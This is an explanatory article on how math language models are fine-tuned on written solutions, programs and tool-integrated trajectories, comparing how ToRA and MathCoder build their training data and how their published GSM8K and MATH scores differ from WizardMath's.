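# Single-step and multi-step reasoning supervision in fine-tuned math models

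## What single-step and multi-step training mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. To make one better at mathematics, developers often train it further on worked examples, each a problem followed by a solution to copy. In some examples, the solution goes directly to the answer without interruption. In others, it contains a few lines of reasoning, a short program, the program's output, and then a continuation that uses the output. "Single-step" and "multi-step" are convenient names for these two kinds of training, but both terms have other meanings in the literature, so two papers that use them may be comparing quite different things.

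### Imitating example solutions

Supervised fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained model to imitate example solutions, token by token, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Take a problem x and an example solution made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token actually found in the example, once it has the problem and all the earlier tokens. The objective is the same one that developers use in pretraining, and only the text is different. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on school mathematics in this way.

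The formula doesn't take into account whether the solution is correct, so correctness has to come from the examples. It gives a digit of the final answer the same weight as a connecting word, and gives a model no credit for favouring a different but equally valid argument. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as "rigid token-by-token imitation" and argue that it tends to overfit long demonstrations. Since language models now write many of the examples, dataset builders commonly use answer filtering, keeping a generated solution only if its final answer is right. For instance, Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *MAmmoTH*, had GPT-4 write programs for existing problems, ran them, and kept those whose results matched the human-annotated answers.

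At test time, the model receives only the problem and writes its solution one token at a time, with each token depending on what it has already written, including any mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that such a model has no way to correct its own errors, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that if a model gets each addition right with probability 0.9, it gets fifty in a row right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent.

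### The benchmarks and how to read a score

Two datasets recur throughout this field, each with training and test problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, consists of grade-school word problems. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and the solver must find how many each person gets if 16 people share them equally. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and people wrote the solutions in ordinary language. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) gives the split in current use as 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions.

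MATH, a harder dataset, contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. One problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i. The language models of 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the test problems, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 out of a sample of 20. Many later papers report results on a subset of 500 test problems known as MATH-500. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created this subset in *Let's Verify Step by Step* when they moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training data.

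A test is out-of-domain if the model was not fine-tuned on training problems from the test's dataset. The same dataset can therefore be in-domain for one model and out-of-domain for another. AQuA-RAT, a collection of multiple-choice algebra questions, is in-domain for MAmmoTH, which was fine-tuned on it, but would be out-of-domain for a model fine-tuned only on GSM8K and MATH.

Accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of test problems for which the model's final answer is right. In MATH, the final answer is boxed at the end of the solution, so a program can extract it and compare it with the reference, allowing for different ways of writing the same number. The reasoning is not graded, which matters more for some models and problems than for others. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, read 50 GSM8K solutions in which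 Google's LaMDA model had reached the right answer and found that two had done so by coincidence.

Researchers may also let a model try several times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. To estimate it with little noise, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples for each problem, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and average over all problems the quantity

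1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

in which C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, it equals 56/252, so pass@5 comes to about 0.78. The obvious shortcut of treating 2/10 as the true success rate gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, and is biased.

A high pass@k shows that the model can produce correct solutions, but not that anyone could identify them without already having the answer. Pass@k can also diverge from single-attempt accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over GSM8K, single-attempt accuracy generally kept rising, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell. The model had become overconfident, and its attempts had become too similar.

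### Three meanings of one phrase and two of the other

"Single-step" can describe a model that gives its answer with no working at all. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, study this case under the name of direct prediction, where the model must produce the result "in a single pass". The phrase can also describe a whole solution, however long, that the model writes without interruption. That is how Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, use it: they class ordinary training from human feedback as single-step because it treats the complete response as one action. And it fits a program that the model writes in one go and a computer runs once, an arrangement that Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, call "a single, post-hoc, execution". (*BoostStep*, a 2025 paper on prompting, adds a further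 complication, since its "single-step reasoning" is one step inside a longer solution.)

"Multi-step" has two main meanings. *A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics* (Wei and Wu, 2025) uses it for reasoning with several intermediate steps, all of which may be plain text from the model. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses it for calling external tools several times. Goldie and colleagues use it in much the same way, and in their set-up the model may write a chain of reasoning before each tool call, so each tool-call step can contain many reasoning steps.

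The definitions conflict most clearly over a chain of thought, a natural-language solution with its intermediate steps written out. It is multi-step in Wei and Wu's usage, but the model produces it in one pass, so the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) classifies detailed step-by-step solutions as single-turn problem solving.

For fine-tuned math models, the more informative distinction is whether the model gets feedback while solving a problem. It may complete the solution in one pass, in words or as a program, or it may receive outside information before it has finished and be able to change course in response. Answer-only training, in which each example contains only the problem and its final answer, is the extreme case of the one-pass approach.

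Feedback here means the output of a tool, which is weaker than being told whether an answer is right. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two. In their terms, a turn ends when the model commits to a final answer and a user, or a reward model standing in for the user, responds to it. In their GSM8K experiments, the response to a wrong answer was a message saying it was wrong. Sending that message requires knowing the correct answer. A Python interpreter only returns the value of the code it receives, so a model can use it even on a problem that nobody has solved.

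### One problem in four formats

A small problem illustrates the differences. How many whole numbers n from 1 to 999 make n² + n divisible by 6? The answer is 666.

In answer-only training, the model learns to predict "666" directly from the question. It has to do the whole calculation in the few passes of computation it takes to output a three-digit number. Nye and colleagues suggest that direct prediction fails on long calculations because the network has a fixed number of layers and cannot do more computation on a harder problem before it starts to answer. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, and 5.2% after fine-tuning on answers alone.

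A written solution supplies the missing lines:

n² + n = n(n + 1). One of two consecutive numbers is always even, so the product is even and we only need to check divisibility by 3. The product is divisible by 3 when n or n + 1 is, which is true unless n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. So two of every three consecutive values of n qualify. There are 999 / 3 = 333 groups of three, so 2 × 333 = 666 values qualify.

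In multi-step training, the model learns to predict every token of the argument as well as the answer, each from the problem and the text so far. When it solves a new problem, it can then use the steps it has already written as memory. Two earlier papers established this format. Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results, such as the carried digits in a long addition, into a "scratchpad" before answering. Wei and colleagues then showed that a sufficiently large model would produce a chain of thought without further training if its prompt contained a few worked examples. They also tested whether the benefit came only from the extra computation that a longer output allows. Prompting the model to print a row of dots before its answer did about as well as prompting for the answer directly, which suggests that the content of the steps matters.

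Writing out steps did not always help early models. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that training on the written solutions in MATH raised accuracy by a relative 10% over training on questions and answers alone, but that making the model write its own solution before answering lowered accuracy. The model's solutions were coherent and on topic but too often wrong to help.

A program solution turns the reasoning into code:

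```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 1000):
    if (n**2 + n) % 6 == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The model learns to predict the code, and the number 666 appears nowhere in the example. The model also doesn't need to notice the pattern of threes, because the interpreter tries all 999 cases. Gao and colleagues introduced this way of splitting the work between model and interpreter as PAL (program-aided language models), and Chen and colleagues proposed nearly the same method at the same time as Program of Thoughts. Both groups prompted existing models. PAL helped most when the arithmetic was hard. On GSM8K, it solved 72.0% of problems with OpenAI's Codex model, compared with 65.6% for a chain of thought with the same model. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits, PAL solved 61.2% and the chain of thought 23.1%.

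In the program format, the model cannot react to the program's output. Suppose it writes `range(1, 999)` instead. Python's `range` stops one short of its upper limit, so the loop never reaches 999, which qualifies, and the program prints 665. The model has already finished writing by then, so 665 stands as its answer.

A tool trajectory, also called tool-integrated reasoning, alternates reasoning, code and the real output of that code. For the same problem it might begin with a look at small cases:

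> It may help to see which small values of n qualify.

```python
print([n for n in range(1, 13) if (n**2 + n) % 6 == 0])
```

The interpreter returns [2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12], and the solution continues:

> The values 1, 4, 7 and 10 are missing, so two of every three consecutive values seem to qualify. That would give 2 × 333 = 666. A full count will confirm it.

```python
print(sum((n**2 + n) % 6 == 0 for n in range(1, 1000)))
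```

The interpreter returns 666, and the model states its answer. Each cycle of writing code, running it and reading the result is an interaction round, and this trajectory has two. If the second program had printed 665, the conflict would have given the model a chance to find the mistake.

Write the trajectory as r₁ a₁ o₁ r₂ a₂ o₂ r₃, with r for reasoning, a for code and o for output. The training loss is then

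L = − log p(r₁a₁ | x) − log p(r₂a₂ | x, r₁a₁o₁) − log p(r₃ | x, r₁a₁o₁r₂a₂o₂).

The outputs o₁ and o₂ appear only to the right of the bar. The model learns to continue from them but not to predict them, because an interpreter will supply them at test time. ToRA (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) and MathCoder (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) brought this format to openly available models, and both leave the outputs out of the loss.

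| Format | What the model is given | What it learns to predict | Feedback before it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The problem | The final answer | None |
| Written solution | The problem and the earlier lines | Every line, and the answer | None |
| Program solution | The problem and the earlier code | The code; the interpreter computes the answer | None |
| Tool trajectory | The problem, the earlier reasoning and code, and the output of each run | Reasoning, code and the answer, but not the outputs | After every run |

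Real systems do not always fit neatly into one row. Cobbe and colleagues marked the calculations in their written solutions so that, at test time, a calculator could fill in each result in place of the model. Each time, the outside feedback is only a single number, inserted where the model has already prepared a place for it. Chen and colleagues sometimes passed a program's result back to the model, though they needed this only for one multiple-choice dataset. In one of their examples, the program finds that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model must still convert that into a time of day to choose among the options. MAmmoTH learned from both written solutions and programs, but never from the two interleaved in one example. It answers with a written solution by default, and a trigger phrase after the question switches it to a program. Yue and colleagues also used a hybrid procedure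 that tries a program first and falls back on a written solution if the program will not run, but this only combines two one-pass formats and does not produce a trajectory.

### The form of a solution and the scoring of its steps

"Step-by-step supervision" can also be ambiguous, because it could refer to how example solutions are written or to how a model's solutions are judged. The four formats differ only in how the example solutions are written. Outcome and process supervision are ways of giving feedback on a solution after it is written. Outcome supervision judges only the final answer, while process supervision judges each step.

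A flawed solution to the divisibility problem might start from the false rule that n² + n is divisible by 6 exactly when 3 does not divide n, then subtract the 333 multiples of 3 from 999 to get the correct answer, 666. The rule fails for n = 1, which gives 2, and for n = 3, which gives 12, but it happens to admit as many numbers as the true rule. Answer filtering would keep this solution, and fine-tuning would then train the model to imitate it, including the false rule. Outcome supervision would also mark the solution correct, whereas process supervision would reject its first step.

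Lightman and colleagues kept the two matters separate. They fine-tuned one model, the generator, on step-by-step solutions with correct final answers, only to make it put each step on its own line. People then labelled the individual steps of its solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues used these labels to train a second model, not the generator. The second model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. Process supervision can also apply to tool trajectories. Goldie and colleagues had a language model judge every action in theirs, whether a tool call or a final answer, given what came before it.

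## How ToRA and MathCoder build and train on tool trajectories

Until late 2023, collections of worked mathematical solutions consisted mostly of prose or of programs, so a model had few tool trajectories to imitate. Two groups had a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4, write them. Gou and colleagues released ToRA on 29 September 2023, and Wang and colleagues released MathCoder six days later. Both groups fine-tuned Meta's openly available Llama 2 and Code Llama, which is Llama 2 after further training on program code. The fine-tuning runs were also similar, with three passes over the data, batches of 128 and sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. The two projects differ mainly in how they made their examples.

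### Collecting trajectories from GPT-4

A ToRA trajectory has the form

τ = r₁ a₁ o₁ … rₙ₋₁ aₙ₋₁ oₙ₋₁ rₙ,

where the last piece of reasoning, rₙ, contains the final answer in a LaTeX box. A short loop produces it. The model receives the problem and writes some reasoning. If that reasoning contains a boxed answer, the loop ends. Otherwise the model goes on to write a program. When it starts the heading of an output block, the software halts it, runs the program and pastes in the real result. Without this interruption, the model would carry on and make up an output of its own. The whole text so far then becomes the input for the next pass.

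Gou and colleagues allowed at most three passes, so a model that is still running code on its third pass cannot comment on the result. In one failed attempt they show, three programs in a row end in error messages, and the grader takes the last message as the model's answer.

The same loop is used to collect examples and to test the finished models. The fine-tuned models receive only the problem, whereas GPT-4 also received instructions and worked examples, because its format was somewhat chaotic without examples. The four examples in Gou and colleagues' paper each use a single round. In one, the task is to convert a point to spherical coordinates with θ between 0 and 2π. The program returns θ = −π/2, which would have been the final answer in a program-only solution, but the closing text adds 2π to bring it into range.

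GPT-4 first attempted every training question in GSM8K and MATH once, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It got 94.4% of the GSM8K questions and 64.3% of the MATH questions right. For each question it got wrong, Gou and colleagues drew ten more attempts by nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the most likely candidates, and kept up to four correct ones. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct attempt to 98.2% for GSM8K and 83.1% for MATH.

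Gou and colleagues had first tried to rescue the failures by giving GPT-4 the human-written solutions from MATH as hints. GPT-4 tended to repeat the hint and disregard the output of its own code, especially where the two disagreed. Such trajectories would have taught a student model to ignore its tools, so the team dropped the idea.

Two filters produced the final corpus. The first removed trajectories with wrong final answers, and the second removed any trajectory in which a program raised an error, even if the final answer was right. Gou and colleagues wanted to keep the model from learning faulty intermediate steps, but the second filter also removed every demonstration of recovering from a program error. The final corpus contains 15,538 examples, with 7,657 from GSM8K and 7,881 from MATH.

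GSM8K has only 7,473 training questions, so some of them must appear more than once. The repeated questions are ones GPT-4 got wrong at first, since a question it solved immediately contributes one trajectory and a question it solved only on resampling can contribute four. The corpus omits questions GPT-4 never solved, so its coverage of MATH varies with difficulty and subject. It covers 97.7% of questions at the easiest level and 68.0% at the hardest. By subject, coverage ranges from 96.3% in algebra to 58.9% in geometry.

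### Output space shaping

Most questions have only one trajectory, which shows the student model one way to solve the problem, although many would work. Gou and colleagues address this with output space shaping, which adds solutions to the same questions, this time without GPT-4.

ToRA first fine-tuned Code Llama models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on the 16,000 examples. It then sampled 64 trajectories per training question and kept those with a correct answer and no code errors. Removing the many duplicates left 233,000 trajectories.

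Gou and colleagues also used the wrong trajectories. They observed that these usually start correctly and go wrong partway through, so they cut each one at every possible line break. A teacher model, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama they had fine-tuned on the corpus, then received the question and the lines before the cut. It completed the solution with greedy decoding, running code where needed. This gave them another 69,000 trajectories.

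Where the trajectory is cut affects what a model can learn from the corrected version. Suppose a model counts the values in the divisibility problem with `range(1, 999)`, gets 665 and submits that as its answer. If the cut comes before the program, the teacher writes its own program and the corrected trajectory doesn't contain the mistake. If the cut comes after the output, the teacher has to continue from the wrong count and can reach 666 only by finding what went wrong, so the corrected trajectory contains both the error and its repair. Because the procedure tries every cut, it can produce both kinds of example.

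Gou and colleagues randomly sampled up to four trajectories per question from the combined pool and added them to the original corpus, producing a training set of 69,000 examples. The number of corrected trajectories happens to be the same. Four additions for every question would have brought the total to about 75,000, so some questions must have supplied fewer. All the final ToRA models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on this set, so the largest learned partly from corrections by a model half its size.

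### New problems for MathCoder

MathCoder also begins with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues collected solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training questions in the style of GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that writes Python, runs it and reasons about the result. They kept the solutions whose answers matched the reference, which left an initial set of 49,000 examples, an average of more than three for each of the about 15,000 training questions. They then fine-tuned the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on these examples to produce a first model, MathCoder-Initial.

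Wang and colleagues then added new problems to the data, whereas ToRA's second stage had added new solutions to existing problems. They saw a wide difficulty gap between grade-school word problems and competition mathematics, and tried to fill it with what they call problem interpolation. They gave GPT-4 one problem from GSM8K and one from MATH, and asked it to write a new problem harder than the first and easier than the second.

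In one case, the GSM8K problem asked how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour. The MATH problem asked for the largest b such that the solutions of x² + bx + 48 = 0 are in the ratio 3 to 1. GPT-4 responded with a problem about friends on a road trip. In each of three cities, they spend half of their remaining money plus a fixed sum ($50, then $30, then $20), and they finish with $40. The solver must find how much they started with, which is $700. The new problem shares with the MATH problem only the need to set up an equation and solve it backwards, and it does not involve a quadratic.

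To check the difficulty of the new problems, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each one with the GSM8K and MATH problems it was based on. GPT-4 rated 83.2% of them harder than the GSM8K problem and 95.6% easier than the MATH problem. These ratings are rough evidence. In one printed comparison, GPT-4 rates a problem about enlarging a garden harder because it "involves solving a quadratic equation", although the squared terms had cancelled in GPT-4's own working and left 20w = 120. When it compares the same garden problem with a MATH problem, it calls the equations linear.

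Wang and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 only a GSM8K problem and asking for a harder one. The new problems were too similar to the originals, sometimes with little more than new names and larger numbers. For instance, a problem about a boy with $20 to spend at the mall became one about a girl with $50 to spend at an amusement park.

The new problems have no reference answers to check solutions against, so Wang and colleagues had MathCoder-Initial generate three solutions to each problem and kept them only if all three gave the same answer. They call this self-distillation, since the model's solutions become training data for the next model. MathCoder-Initial was cheaper to use than GPT-4, and they considered it accurate enough because it already solved 77.3% of the test problems in GSM8K and 44.0% of those in MATH.

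Agreement between solutions is a weaker test than a match with a known answer, because three solutions from the same model can share a misreading of the question. The rule also favours problems the model already answers consistently. These additions expanded the dataset, MathCodeInstruct, from 49,000 to 80,000 examples, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama 2 and Code Llama models on all of it. The public copy, MathLLM's *MathCodeInstruct*, has 79,100 rows. Gou and colleagues released ToRA's models and training scripts, but their repository offered only sample data, and the 16,000-example corpus was still under internal review.

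### Training on text and code but not on outputs

Both projects leave the interpreter's outputs out of the loss, as in the two-round example earlier. For a trajectory with n pieces of reasoning, the loss is

L = − Σᵢ log p(rᵢ aᵢ | x, r₁ a₁ o₁ … rᵢ₋₁ aᵢ₋₁ oᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to n,

where x is the problem and aₙ is empty, because the last piece of reasoning has no program after it. In words, training raises the probability of every token of reasoning and code, given the problem and everything before that token, including the real outputs.

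Gou and colleagues' equation differs slightly because its sum starts with r₂a₂. Read literally, it applies no loss to the first reasoning and the first program, but this is almost certainly an indexing error. The finished ToRA models average 1.02 rounds per problem, so the typical trajectory is r₁ a₁ o₁ r₂. If the loss skipped the first round, the model would be trained on little more than the closing sentence and would never learn to write the program it needs at test time.

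Wang and colleagues describe the same rule token by token. They compute the ordinary fine-tuning loss and set it to zero wherever a token belongs to an execution result:

L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

with mₜ = 0 for tokens of output and mₜ = 1 for all others. They expect this to let the model concentrate on solving the problem.

Besides zeroing the loss, which changes what the model learns to write, MathCoder uses a second kind of masking that changes what the model can read. Wang and colleagues pack several examples into one long input to save computation, then prevent the model from attending across the boundaries so that a token in one solution cannot draw on the solution to an unrelated problem.

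Wang and colleagues added four special tokens to the model's vocabulary to separate the parts of a solution. Three mark the start of a block of text, code or execution results, and the fourth marks the end of any block. The model learns to write the tokens for text and code along with the content. At test time, when the model ends a block, the software checks the opening token. If the block contains code, the software runs it, appends the result in a separate block and lets the model continue. ToRA separates the parts with ordinary code formatting and the heading of an output block.

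MathCoder and ToRA also run code differently. MathCoder's programs run in a Jupyter notebook, which keeps variables in memory from one program to the next. In one interpolated problem, birds fly 250 miles south and then 100 miles back north every 15 days, and the task is to find how far south they are after 75 days. MathCoder-Initial solved it in three rounds. The first program computed the net distance per cycle (150 miles), the second computed the number of cycles (5), and the third multiplied the two stored variables to get 750. ToRA's prompt specifies functions that take no arguments, so each program tends to include its own data.

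MathCoder's design suits solutions with many small rounds, and Wang and colleagues allow up to 32. In practice, length is the tighter limit, because their released deployment script caps the problem and solution together at 2,048 tokens. A solution that used all 32 rounds would have at most 64 tokens per round on average.

### A worked trajectory

The divisibility problem shows how the loss applies to a trajectory that contains a mistake. The reasoning predicts the correct count, the first program stops one number too early, and a second round corrects the error.

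| Part | Text | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| x | How many whole numbers n from 1 to 999 make n² + n divisible by 6? | No |
| r₁ | n² + n = n(n + 1) is always even, so it is enough that 3 divides n or n + 1. Two of every three consecutive values qualify, which predicts 2 × 333 = 666. A program can check this. | Yes |
| a₁ | `print(sum((n**2 + n) % 6 == 0 for n in range(1, 999)))` | Yes |
| o₁ | 665 | No |
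| r₂ | The count is one short of the prediction. The range stops at 998, but 999 also qualifies, because 3 divides it. The upper limit should be 1000. | Yes |
| a₂ | `print(sum((n**2 + n) % 6 == 0 for n in range(1, 1000)))` | Yes |
| o₂ | 666 | No |
| r₃ | The count now agrees with the argument. The answer is 666. | Yes |

The number 666 appears in r₁ as a prediction, in o₂ as output, and in r₃ as the answer. The model learns to write it in r₁ and r₃, but not in o₂. The 665 is also excluded from the loss, yet the second round depends on it. Training on r₂ teaches the model what to write when a count disagrees with an argument, and it can learn this only because the wrong count stays in the input.

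Mistakes in the code still count toward the loss when the outputs are masked. The faulty upper limit in a₁ counts as much as the correct one in a₂, so this example trains the model to make the error as well as to repair it. Both projects apply the loss to all reasoning and code, even if a later round corrects it.

ToRA's filters would keep this trajectory because the final answer is right and the wrong count didn't produce an error message. If the first program had crashed on a misspelt variable name, ToRA would have discarded the whole trajectory, even if the second round fixed the error. MathCoder's filter for GPT-4's solutions checks only the final answer, so it would keep both versions.

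Gou and colleagues print a two-round solution in which ToRA corrects its mathematical approach. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares whose difference is 133. The first program treats the unknowns as symbols, and the interpreter returns an algebraic expression that still contains one of them, which is plainly not an answer. ToRA then factors the difference of squares instead, x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y). Since 133 is 1 × 133 or 7 × 19, the two numbers are 67 and 66 or 13 and 6. The second program only has to add 13² and 6², which gives 205.

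### Steps that the filters do not check

Filtering solutions by their answers can keep one that contains a false step, even with ToRA's check for code errors. Neither ToRA nor MathCoder checks whether the reasoning is true or whether a program computes what the text describes, so fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every step of a solution that passes, including any false ones.

Both papers display solutions that reach a right answer despite a wrong step. In one ToRA example, the task is to find the real x that is not in the domain of 1 / (|x² − 6x + 8| + |x² + x − 6|). The denominator is zero only where both quadratics are zero, which happens at x = 2. ToRA gives this answer, but it also writes that a quadratic equation has real roots unless it is identically zero. That is false, since x² + 1 = 0 has no real roots. Its program then names two sets `roots1` and `roots2`, although each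 contains every real number except the roots. The set operations that follow happen to be right for these sets, and the program returns 2.

In a more striking example from Wang and colleagues, MathCoder gets every intermediate result wrong but still reaches the correct answer. A triangle has corners A(0, 0), B(9, 6) and C(6, 12). Point D lies on AB with 2·AD = DB, point E on BC with 2·BE = EC, and point F on CA with 2·CF = FA. The problem asks for the area of triangle DEF as a fraction of the area of ABC. Each point is one third of the way along its side, so D is (3, 2), E is (8, 8) and F is (4, 8). MathCoder reverses the ratios and places the points two thirds of the way along, at (6, 4), (7, 10) and (2, 4). By symmetry, the inner triangle has the same area either way, so the answer is still 1/3.

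Wang and colleagues say this solution uses the conditions of the problem correctly. They also say that a purely written solution finds the right coordinates, though it makes the same mistake. Researchers can overlook such an error even when they pick a few solutions for display, and a filter that checks only the final number will certainly miss it. These are solutions to test problems, not training examples, but a training solution with the same flaw would pass either project's filters.

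ToRA's requirement that the code run cleanly catches some bad steps. *THOR*, a 2026 method that trains by reward, builds on the related observation that a successful tool call partway through a solution strongly predicts a correct final answer. It therefore optimises individual code steps as well as the whole solution. But code that runs can still be wrong, as in the triangle example, where both of MathCoder's programs ran without error on the wrong points.

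Filtering by final answer also excludes proofs, which have no final number to compare with a reference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MathCoder cannot solve theorem-proving problems, and add that relying on GPT-4 for the data ties MathCoder's abilities to GPT-4's.

The table sets out where the two designs part ways.

| | ToRA | MathCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | GSM8K and MATH | GSM8K and MATH, plus interpolated problems |
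| Examples from GPT-4 | 16,000 | 49,000 |
| What the second stage adds | New solutions to the same questions | New questions with solutions |
| Model that writes the additions | Fine-tuned Code Llama models of 7 to 34 billion parameters | GPT-4 for the questions, a fine-tuned Code Llama of 34 billion parameters for the solutions |
| Test for keeping an addition | Correct final answer and no code errors | Three solutions with the same answer |
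| Use of wrong solutions | A teacher model completes them from each possible cut | None |
| Final training set | 69,000 | 80,000 |
| Marking of the parts | Ordinary code formatting | Special tokens |
| Form of the code | Functions that carry their own data | Notebook programs that share variables |
| Limit on rounds at test time | 3 | 32 |

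## What the published scores of ToRA and MathCoder show

Both projects compared their models with WizardMath, a fine-tuned Llama 2 that solves problems in prose, which they treated as the best openly available model of the time. *WizardMath* (2023) reports that its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 81.6% of the GSM8K test problems but only 22.7% of those in MATH. ToRA-70B and the MathCoder model of the same size roughly doubled the MATH score, to 49.7% and 45.1%.

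Each cell in the table gives accuracy on GSM8K and then on MATH, in percent, with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Starting model | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | Llama 2 | 54.9 / 10.7 | 63.9 / 14.0 | – | 81.6 / 22.7 |
| MathCoder-L | Llama 2 | 64.2 / 23.3 | 72.6 / 29.9 | – | 83.9 / 45.1 |
| MathCoder-CL | Code Llama | 67.8 / 30.2 | 74.1 / 35.9 | 81.7 / 45.2 | – |
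| ToRA | Llama 2 | 68.8 / 40.1 | 72.7 / 43.0 | – | 84.3 / 49.7 |
| ToRA-Code | Code Llama | 72.6 / 44.6 | 75.8 / 48.1 | 80.7 / 50.8 | – |

On GSM8K, ToRA's lead over WizardMath shrinks from 13.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 2.7 at 70 billion, probably because a large model gets most grade-school arithmetic right without help. On MATH, the lead stays between 27 and 30 points at every size.

Wang and colleagues also reported that MathCoder outperformed GPT-4 on MATH, 45.2% to 42.5%, when GPT-4 reasoned in prose. With its own code interpreter, GPT-4 solved 69.7%. The best ToRA-Code model also beat GPT-4 reasoning in prose, but scored just below the 51.8% that GPT-4 reached by writing programs.

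### What differed besides the format

WizardMath learned from written solutions and the other two from tool trajectories, but that was only one of several differences.

The most obvious difference is that ToRA and MathCoder could use a code interpreter during the test to run Python, including a library for symbolic algebra, and WizardMath could not. An interpreter can help even a model that was not trained on trajectories. In Gou and colleagues' results, prompting the original Llama 2 70B to write programs instead of prose raised its MATH score from 14.4% to 18.3%, and the same change raised GPT-4's from 42.5% to 51.8%.

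The models also had different teachers. GPT-4 wrote the first trajectories for both ToRA and MathCoder, while WizardMath's solutions came from an early version of WizardLM 70B, a general-purpose model built on Llama, and ChatGPT judged individual steps at a later stage. (In the rival papers, Gou and colleagues instead list ChatGPT as the model behind WizardMath's data, and Wang and colleagues list GPT-4.) A revised version of *WizardMath*, from after September 2024, gives some idea of how much a teacher matters. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 in producing the training data, the MATH score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model dropped from 48.1% to 43.5%.

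WizardMath's fine-tuning set was also smaller. It held at most 15,000 mathematical solutions, plus 1,500 general conversations, compared with 69,000 examples for ToRA and 80,000 for MathCoder, some of them on newly written problems. This difference in size probably explains little of ToRA's lead, since ToRA-70B scored 47.3% on MATH after training on only the 16,000 trajectories from GPT-4.

All three 70-billion-parameter models in the table began as Llama 2, so the starting model doesn't explain the differences between their scores. ToRA's highest score, 50.8%, came from a model that began as Code Llama. Across the two projects, models built on Code Llama scored between 4.5 and 6.9 points higher on MATH than models of the same size built on Llama 2. In their abstract, Gou and colleagues attribute a score of 44.6% and a 22-point lead over WizardMath-70B to "ToRA-7B", but that is the score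 of ToRA-Code-7B, which began as Code Llama. The version built on Llama 2 scored 40.1%.

WizardMath should have benefited from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own solutions and training favours the ones that score well. ToRA and MathCoder had no such stage. WizardMath's developers rewrote the GSM8K and MATH questions over eight rounds into easier and harder variants, 96,000 in all. One reward model scored the quality of each question, another scored the steps of each solution, and the reward was the product of the two scores. In the revised *WizardMath*, a similar stage raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 35.6% to 43.5% on MATH.

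At least four differences besides the format contributed to the gap between the two systems' scores at 70 billion parameters, and they did not all favor the same system. These differences may also depend on one another, since training on trajectories is of little use to a model that has no interpreter at test time. Attributing the gap to the format would require comparing two models that are alike in everything else.

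Wang and colleagues cautiously wrote that MathCoder's advantage is "likely attributed to" WizardMath's having trained only on written solutions. They were comparing their smallest model with WizardMath-70B. On the two main benchmarks, the smallest MathCoder leads by 0.6 points on MATH but trails by 17.4 on GSM8K, so its higher average comes from other datasets.

ToRA and MathCoder themselves provide a useful check, because they share a format, a starting model and GPT-4 as the original teacher. At 7 billion parameters, ToRA still beats MathCoder by 16.8 points on MATH. That is more than MathCoder's own lead of 12.6 points over WizardMath at that size. Differences in data and procedure can evidently move a score as far as the supposed effect of the format. (The gap between the two narrows to 4.6 points at 70 billion.)

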